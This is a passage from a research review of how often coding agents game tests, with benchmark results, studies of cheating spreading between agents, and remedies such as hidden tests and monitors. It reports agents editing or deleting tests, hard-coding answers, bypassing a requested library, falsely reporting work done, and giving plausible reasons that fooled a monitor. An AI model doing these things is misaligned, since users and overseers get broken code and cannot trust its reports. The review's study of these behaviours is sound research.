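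The prompt told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found one that was wrong, so any pass meant the agent had violated its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory checks, and o3 passed 49%. Agents committed far fewer violations on contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 with one changed value (2.9%).

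These rates are high, but they don't measure how often the code was faulty. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got more than 79% of their passes on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks by editing the tests. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a wrong check in scikit-learn and explained why it was wrong. It disobeyed the prompt, but the project's code may have been fine. Gabor and colleagues consider such corrections arguably desirable. OpenAI's models more often tailored the code to the tests, particularly when only one value had changed, which put wrong behaviour into the program. Users can spot an edited test more easily because it appears in the list of changed files.

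Letting an agent submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed increased violations on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models, and the share of ordinary SWE-bench tasks solved from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Ozer and Nti in which the only pressure that raised cheating was telling the agent that its previous attempts had failed.

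Agents cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a complicated project, an agent has to understand a lot of code even to take a shortcut.

### Sound tests and ambiguous ones

Most tests in real projects don't contradict the request, so EvilGenie is closer to normal work. Of its 154 problems, 145 had tests that any correct program would pass. The other nine were ambiguous because their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the rules of the problem. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could read and edit the test files. The table shows how many problems had each outcome.

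| Outcome | Codex, sound | Claude Code, sound | Gemini CLI, sound | Codex, ambiguous | Claude Code, ambiguous | Gemini CLI, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest but wrong | 31 | 51 | 54 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Heuristic | 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Specialised to the tests | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Changed the tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
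| Deleted the tests | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the three agents, specialised code appeared in four of 435 attempts on problems with sound tests (0.9%) and nine of 27 attempts on ambiguous problems (33%). The ambiguous problems made up only 6% of the set but accounted for more than two-thirds of the specialised code. Nine ambiguous problems are too few to estimate the second rate precisely, but the difference is far too large to be chance. It suggests that agents rarely specialise code when an honest solution would pass the tests, but often do when it wouldn't.

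If so, the quality of the tests affects how often agents cheat as well as how many mistakes the tests miss. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests or descriptions in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks.

Of the 30 Claude Code heuristics in the table, 24 failed the visible tests, so they were mostly poor attempts at hard problems rather than attempts to fit the tests. Gemini deleted test files only after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the one case where it changed the tests, its final program also passed the original tests.

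GPT-5 fitted its code to the tests far more often on the ambiguous problems than on the contest problems in ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is plainly wrong. Another difference is that the ImpossibleBench prompt told agents what to do about a bad test.

### Differences between models

Anthropic measures this behaviour on coding tasks chosen because they tempt models to cheat. Gabor and colleagues cite the system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. An automated classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found cheating in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on longer tasks. On their own benchmark, they found no clear trend across models over time, although Anthropic's reasoning models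 cheated less with each generation. They warn that newer models solve more of a fixed set of problems honestly, so these models may just cheat on harder problems instead.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios several times each and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table shows eight of the models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from a news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

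| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The rates in the table cover more than fitting code to tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the tracker also counts cases where an agent meets a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates also depend on how tempting the scenarios are, and Gray Swan keeps those private so that developers can't train on them. The table is therefore good evidence that models differ enormously, but a team can't tell from it how often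 its own agent will game a test.

Training may explain much of the difference between models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever its code passes the tests, even if it cheated. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used software to review a model's attempts at its training tasks. The review flagged overfitting to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, tampering with the grading software in 8.3%, and tampering with the tests themselves in 3.7%. Attempts with these behaviours passed less often than the average attempt, so in many of them the agent may already have been stuck before it turned to these behaviours.

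Khalifa and colleagues found that a model can also learn to cheat from examples. They trained eight small models on an arithmetic puzzle with a test file that the models could rewrite. With reinforcement learning alone, two of the eight learned to cheat. The researchers then started again with the other six, first training them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on 96% of the puzzles.

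The behaviour carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval's short Python problems, the share of the same model's passing solutions that were specialised to the tests or gamed them in some other way rose from 3% to 38%. These are small models in an artificial setting, but developers commonly train new models on the output of older ones.

### Rates in ordinary use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions instead of benchmark tasks, which deliberately tempt agents to cheat. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A language model screened each session for overselling (presenting work as more complete or better checked than it was) and monitor evasion (weakening tests, reviews or other oversight without the user's permission).

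| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed signs of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. In one example, an agent had to update a project's integration tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and said it had converted the tests.

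Zhang puts the rate of each behaviour at around 2%, but that figure covers only the public sessions. Across both collections, severe overselling occurred in about 1% of sessions. The large gap between the collections could come from the users, their projects, the models they chose or the instructions they gave. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different set of tasks.

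Neither behaviour is the same as fitting code to tests. An agent can oversell its work without gaming any tests, and a judge reading the conversation may see no sign of code that was fitted to them. The rubric for severe cases was also designed to avoid false alarms, so it probably missed some real ones. The study is better evidence of how often users receive a seriously misleading report than of how often agents fit their code to tests.

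*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents misbehaving, and 45 of them (1.2%) involve tampering with tests. That figure is a share of complaints rather than sessions, and it excludes tampering that users didn't notice.

### When an agent sees a shortcut accepted

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one agent has cheated and got away with it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions in total, and fixed the design, sample size and analysis of each experiment before running it. The tasks were ImpossibleBench contest problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. Every agent was told not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and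 to stop and explain why if it couldn't complete the task.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

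In the first round, when there was nothing yet to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that statement cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such statement cheated in 4 of 68. This matters for ordinary use because a user who tells a coding agent to make every test pass is giving it much the same instruction.

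The next table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, for three models and different numbers of accepted cheats in the record. Each percentage is out of 78 agents.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But rankings like this may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

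Vaid suggests that agents take the label as permission and that the record shows them a method that works. There is evidence for both explanations. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%, so approval makes a difference. But when the record had no labels and didn't mention acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still cheated, many more than when they worked alone. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

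The effect also lasted into the next task, but only within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. After a single planted cheat, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

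These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys, because Vaid changed one thing at a time. They are less useful for estimating how often the problem arises, because every task had a faulty test, most of the first cheats were planted, and a real team's tests would reject far fewer honest solutions.

### What lowers the rate, and what it costs

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the contest problems with contradictory tests. In the loosest, they asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. In the strictest, they told it to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one, and not shape the code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. Performance on the original problems didn't change significantly.

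The same approach was much less effective in whole projects. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models security puzzles, where cheating mostly meant looking up the answer. Increasingly strict prompts reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it for four of the models.

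Letting agents report a bad test works better for some models. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. The agents solved slightly fewer ordinary tasks, because they sometimes gave up on one they could have finished. Someone also has to answer the reports, which is a burden if the agent was meant to work unattended. The option doesn't always prevent cheating, since Vaid's agents all had it and most still copied an accepted cheat.

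Telling the agent about a known fault in a test helps. When Vaid added a note about the fault to the record, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44%. GPT-5.6-terra's share also fell by about half, to 32%, but GPT-5.6-luna's fell only from 95% to 81%.

Making the tests read-only stops the agent from editing them. Zhong and colleagues found this particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, and the agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as before. The agent can still write code that works only for the tested cases, because it can read what the tests expect. Read-only tests also prevent legitimate edits when a change to the program requires a change to its tests. A team could let the agent propose such edits and have a person approve them.

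Hiding all the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. Without visible tests, agents lose the kind of feedback that helped GPT-5.6 fix honest mistakes in Tao and colleagues' experiments. Developers can keep most of that benefit by showing the agent some of the tests and keeping the rest hidden for a final check. For teams of agents, Vaid similarly recommends that the system mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

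Warnings from other agents reduced cheating in Vaid's teams if they came early. When an unlabelled record showed one agent cheating, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12 agents, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

A second model can also check the work for cheating, but how well this works depends on the size of the task. On EvilGenie's contest problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65% of the cheating and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50%. In some missed cases, the agent had given a plausible reason for the behaviour the altered test required, and the monitor accepted it. Having a second model read every change also makes each task more expensive.

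Companies that train models have stronger remedies. The Qwen Team removed training tasks with unclear requests or mismatched tests and monitored the model's behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating, such as by finding the published fix, fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

Some training remedies for cheating also make the model worse at the task. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict warning against cheating to the training prompts, their Qwen model stopped cheating but also stopped solving the arithmetic puzzles. With a milder warning, it solved about 40%. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, with almost no cheating and about 78% of the puzzles solved. This method requires a reliable way to check every example for correctness. That is easy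 for arithmetic puzzles, but for most software the only automatic check is another set of tests.

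## Whole programs built against a visible test suite

When agents write a whole program, there may be more code than anyone can read, so a visible test suite becomes the main evidence that the program works. Such a suite often checks features one at a time, but people use them together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' programs pass tests of single features but fail when the features have to work together.

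### Features that work only on their own

SpecBench has 30 tasks, each to write a program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from 1,500 lines, for a program that reads the data format JSON, to 110,000 lines, for the kernel of an operating system. The visible tests check individual features. The hidden tests combine those features, and the specification warns the agent that users will do the same. Each reference solution passes both sets. If *v* is the share of visible tests that a program passes and *h* is the share of hidden tests, the gap is

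*Δ* = *v* − *h*

One task is to write a database that answers SQL queries. A query can combine two tables, such as employees and departments (JOIN), sort the rows into groups (GROUP BY), and keep only the groups that meet a condition (HAVING). The visible tests check each of these separately, and agents often wrote separate code for each. One such program passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. When a hidden query grouped employees by a column from the departments table, the grouping code couldn't find the column, because the program had no shared record of which columns a join had brought in. The task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points.

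Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 attempts using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% for almost every combination of agent and method, while scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but none eliminated the gap.

The largest gaps were in the largest programs. No gap exceeded 21 points for tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, but the largest reached 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The fit is loose, with an *R*² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

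Two features of the benchmark may exaggerate the effect of size. First, the large programs are about nine times as long as the small ones but have almost the same number of visible tests, averaging 54 and 53 respectively. A real project would normally gain tests as it grew. Second, each step was limited to ten minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a run usually took two to four hours, which may be plenty of time to write a JSON reader but far too little for a kernel.

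### More search and more tests

In each run, software outside the agent repeatedly prompted it to improve the program. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The first extended a single version each time, the second did the same but kept the version with the best visible score, and the third, AIDE, could branch from any promising version. The gap remained with all three, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points with each method.

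A search can make the result worse, as it did in one of Codex's attempts at a C compiler. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new version recognised each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it because of its higher visible score.

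An earlier study in the paper's appendix found a similar trend when agents tried to speed up small routines that run on graphics processors. After ten steps, 26.4% of the tasks showed a gain on the visible measure but no gain when the routine ran inside a full program. After 100 steps, the figure was 57.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving agents visible tests that combined features. This reduced the gap from 35 points to nine on the SQL database, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. They suggest that better tests help when the agent could already do the work but had no sign that it was needed. An agent may struggle to satisfy the extra tests without breaking something else when the combinations are hard to get right.

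### Why a gap is not always reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call *Δ* the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as evidence that the agent gamed the tests. That description fits the table of stored answers but not the SQL database, whose failure they themselves say was not deliberate. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures were features that didn't work together or edge cases the agent had missed.

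As Khalifa and colleagues warned, ordinary mistakes also make programs fail hidden tests, and the resulting gap can be large. Suppose a program passes every visible test, but each feature fails in one out of ten other uses. If a hidden test combines four features and their faults are independent, the program has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of passing it, which leaves a gap of 34 points. The gap would widen if tests of larger programs combined more features, which could partly explain why it grows with program size.

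A small gap can also mislead. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, and some of the C compiler attempts had no gap because they didn't work. The hidden pass rate is therefore the better measure of a program's quality. The gap is still useful to a team that sees only the visible result, because it measures how far that result overstates the program's quality.

### A demo that passes without the library

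A program can also pass every test and still not be what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of components for web pages. The original is written for the React framework, and the agents had to write a version for another framework, Angular. The instructions required a reusable library, meaning code that other programmers can build into their own applications.

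The Microsoft researchers had 222 tests that compared the new table's behaviour with the original's in a web browser. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. The agents built the demo themselves. They could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made nine attempts in GitHub's Copilot CLI. In three, the agent had no access to the tests. In another three, it could run them but was told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the other three, it could run them without that instruction. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for four things: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. The table shows the results for each condition.

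| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed (of 222) | Parts of the library bypassed (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the caution | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Without the caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
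| Without the caution | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries. With them, 11 of 12 attempts passed 221 or 222 tests. The other attempt, in which GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, passed 161. But in seven of the 12, the demo bypassed at least part of the library, as if the shop had asked for an averaging function that all its pages could use and the agent had written the calculation directly into the one page that the tests open.

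To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. For column resizing, they replaced the method that sets a column's width with one that does nothing, then reran the 29 resizing tests. In one of Claude's attempts, 12 of them failed, so the demo had depended on the library. In one of GPT-5.5's, all 29 still passed because the demo contained its own resizing code. The libraries included 12 parts that the demos didn't use, and disabling them never changed a result. In eight more cases, the library lacked the part, so there was nothing to disable. One of GPT-5.5's attempts was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, although its final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the components it had delivered.

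Every test here was sound, so a correct library would have passed them all. On EvilGenie's contest problems, agents rarely wrote specialised code when the tests were sound. The results may differ because a contest program only has to give the right answers, which its tests check. The request here also required reusable code, which no test checked for.

The tests did help when the agent used the library. In four of Claude's attempts, the demo relied on the library for all four parts and passed all 222 tests, compared with an average of 177 when Claude worked without the tests. Those gains came from more work as well as better information, since Claude took 65 to 221 minutes with the tests and 17 to 27 without them. With the tests, Claude also skipped work that didn't help pass them. All three libraries it built without the tests came with their own unit tests and a packaging file, while none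 of the six built with the tests had either.

Eighteen attempts at one task are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere, or to tell whether the caution made a difference. The scores for the libraries built without the tests are also slightly uncertain because the researchers had to write a demo for each one. They estimate the remaining error at no more than eight tests per attempt, well below the 33 to 74 tests that these libraries failed.

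When the researchers wrote the demos, a library could pass only if it actually worked. A team could use the same remedy by writing its own small application on top of the library it has asked for and testing that application.

### Large projects that companies chose to publish

In early 2026, several companies described much larger programs that agents had written with little or no human-written code. The projects ran for days or months, and some of the programs have real users. The companies also explain how they checked the work, which the benchmarks can't show.

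These published projects are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. Even if one project had been picked at random and had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. These weren't picked at random. Companies decide which projects to write about, and Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI all sell coding agents. Failed attempts seldom appear, though Carlini describes some in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. When he gave earlier Claude models the same task, those before Claude Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

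Compilers and browsers are also unusual in having published standards, extensive tests and open-source versions that a model may have seen in training. Most companies' software has none of these. But Carlini chose the compiler to find the limits of what agents could do, so it may have exposed faults that an easier project would not have.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite. It passes 99% of GCC's torture tests, a set of more than 900 C programs that developers use to check compilers.

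Carlini put most of his effort into the checks. He found test suites, wrote scripts to build existing open-source programs, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. He also adapted the test software to the agents, so that it printed only a few lines, kept the details in a log, and offered a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests.

Compiling the kernel was one huge job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore wrote a different kind of check, which compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the software narrowed down the selection. This let agents work on different bugs at the same time.

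The compiler never produced compact enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls GCC for that stage. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Near the end, fixes and new features often broke existing functions, and Carlini says this still happened frequently after he added stricter automatic checks on each change. He warns that when agents work unsupervised, people can easily take a passing test suite to mean that the work is finished, which he says is seldom true.

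Others have since tested the compiler in ways its developers had not. In one report, it miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another, meaning that those programs ran but gave wrong results. Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher whose research group made both generators, followed up on the report. He reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to Codex, which could compare the result with those of two established compilers. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 random programs from each generator and found no more errors.

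The bugs were basic, and many were in conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who hasn't read the C standard carefully. But a compiler that could do little more than pass its tests would probably have needed far more than 11 repairs. Its design could handle C in general, though Regehr had thought it might be too specialised to the original tests. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reached a fairly similar verdict. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him as calling the compiler "a competent textbook implementation".

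Zhao and colleagues ran the compiler on SpecBench's tests and found a fault that the random programs couldn't reveal. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the hidden failures involved invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that defined the same variable twice and another that called a function with too many arguments. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so the agents never had to make the compiler reject one. An untested requirement is a simpler explanation for these failures than reward hacking, which is how Zhao and colleagues also classify them.

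On the same SpecBench task, agents working alone had a median gap of 55 points, compared with 14.5 for this compiler. The agents that built the compiler had two weeks, hundreds of tests and a person who kept improving the checks, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, announced that agents had spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The project's automatic checks were failing, and none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) that the blogger tried compiled cleanly.

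Within days, Cursor had added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026) followed them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, but some buttons had the wrong style and a large plus sign floated near one of them.

Wilson Lin, the project's engineer, writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor deliberately let agents commit code with errors in it, whereas the blogger had suspected that they never ran the compiler. When every commit had to be perfect, one small mistake halted the whole system because many agents left their own tasks to fix it at once. With some errors allowed, the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady because other agents soon fixed the mistakes.

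At that speed, 100 commits could represent only six minutes of work, so the blogger's finding doesn't prove that the browser had never compiled. But Cursor didn't offer outsiders a version that was known to work. Lin later concluded that such a system needs a separate "green" branch, a copy of the code that an agent regularly checks and repairs before release. Without a step like this, faulty code can reach users even when the compiler has reported the error.

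*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes the other checks. The agents had copies of the official web standards and could compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. Lin also valued Rust because its compiler catches many mistakes. In a demonstration, the browser loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because the agents had switched it off while still building support for it.

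The agents also met the request in ways that Lin hadn't intended. They were supposed to write the browser from scratch, but they used an existing library to calculate page layouts. One added an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing a new one. Lin blames his instructions, which hadn't said which libraries were off limits. Listing the forbidden libraries in a later run corrected the problem. As with the Angular library, a screenshot can't reveal the use of existing code because the finished page looks the same either way.

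No human intervened during a run, but people did a lot of work between runs. The first version's design could not grow into a full browser, and Lin's team rewrote the instructions as they learned what was missing. They had to state that speed mattered and enforce time limits. They also added tools to deal with code that used up memory or got stuck, problems the agents didn't always notice.

Cursor never meant the browser for everyday use. Wilson Lin's follow-up that July, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, called it a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". Lin's team had redesigned the system and set it to rebuild the database SQLite in Rust from its documentation, which runs to 835 pages according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). The old system had struggled with the same job. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle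 most coding* reports that every version of the new system passed 100% of the test suite, while the old one got stuck in conflicts between its agents' changes. The new system clearly coordinates its agents better, but how much its score shows about the result's closeness to SQLite depends on how well the suite tests features in combination, since SpecBench's SQL database also passed every visible test.

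The blogger also built a browser in response to Cursor's project. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days with a single Codex agent. The browser had 20,000 lines of code, used no outside Rust packages, and displayed his blog. The two browsers differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the smaller one shows that a million lines of code is a poor measure of what agents have achieved.

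### OpenAI's internal product

The OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes started with an empty project in August 2025. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests and linters. Three engineers, later seven, had directed the work and merged about 1,500 sets of changes. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

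The linters mainly enforce a fixed structure. Each area of the product has six layers, ordered from basic data types to the user interface, and code in one layer may depend only on the layers before it. Other rules limit file size and require consistent names and logs. Lopopolo says that teams normally impose this much structure only once they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

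These rules keep the code orderly but don't check whether the product does what its users want, so the agents also run the application. Given a bug report, Codex can reproduce the fault, record a video of it, write a fix, and record a second video of the application working. Other agents then review the change, and Codex revises it until they approve it. Human review is optional. Few checks can block a change, and if a test fails unpredictably, the team often just reruns it later.

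The agents copied whatever they found in the project, including its weaker code. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the code. They then wrote their standards as rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which an engineer can approve in under a minute. The engineers also set priorities, turn users' comments into requirements and judge the results.

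The product's daily use is evidence that a program without human-written code can be good enough for real work. However, its users are mostly colleagues, who can report a fault and tolerate it for a while. Lopopolo writes that the product "breaks, and gets fixed", but doesn't say how often, so readers can't compare how reliable it is with a product that people wrote. He also cautions that Codex's ability to complete a whole feature depends on the tools built for this project, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same without a similar investment.

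### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM's team went furthest in removing people from coding, since its members neither write nor review the code. The software manages who can access a company's other services, so a mistake could let an intruder in. The team's main safeguard is a set of hidden scenarios, each covering a complete user task.

Some of StrongDM's software contains language models, whose responses vary, so a single pass or failure isn't very informative. In a statement Willison quotes, the team says it measures "satisfaction" instead. Simulated users run through all the scenarios, and the score is the proportion of runs that would probably satisfy a real user. A language model can make that judgment.

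Running so many tests against real services would be slow and expensive, and some would be dangerous. The team therefore had agents use public documentation to build working imitations of six services, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive. The imitations also had to work with existing software libraries for connecting to the real services, which gave the agents an outside standard to meet. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that it couldn't risk on a live service.

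This method should catch faults like the SQL database's, because each scenario uses many features together. It also makes tailoring code to particular tests harder. But if the team keeps sending the results back to the agents, the agents can still gradually fit the software to the scenarios, as the students in the 2015 study did with tests they couldn't see. The satisfaction score also depends on a model's judgment, and an imitation of Slack may behave differently from Slack in cases that neither the documentation nor the libraries cover.

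People still had to decide what to build, write the scenarios or have agents write them, and pay for the computing. The team's guideline was to spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison visited the three-person team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the imitation services and the simulated users. He thought the cost would make the approach much less attractive. He gives no figures for how many faults reached customers. StrongDM has published one of its programs, a data store of about 32,000 lines, so outsiders can test it as Regehr tested the compiler.

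## Successive changes that no human checks

Most work on a program comes after its first version, and each change builds on earlier ones. In the large projects that companies published, people looked at the results between runs and improved the instructions or the checks. When an agent handles one request after another and nobody checks the results, it can build on its own earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent gets the shop's rounding wrong, reports the job as finished, and is then asked for a page listing every product rated 3 or higher. A product with ratings of 2 and 3 will be missing from that page, even if the agent writes the page itself correctly.

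### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta designed BOBA-Bench to measure how much damage such mistakes do. Its 280 chains of 20 requests come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of history in which the developers changed code and tests together. The tests they added serve as hidden tests, and a language model wrote the agent's instructions from those tests. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' own changes passed the hidden tests at all 20 steps.

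The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request. It can run code, write its own tests and read the project's history, but it can't see the earlier conversations and isn't told that the request is part of a chain. After each submission, the grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, except those that a later request made obsolete. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the code passed.

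Ten models attempted every chain eight times in mini-SWE-agent. The table shows the percentage of attempts with each outcome.

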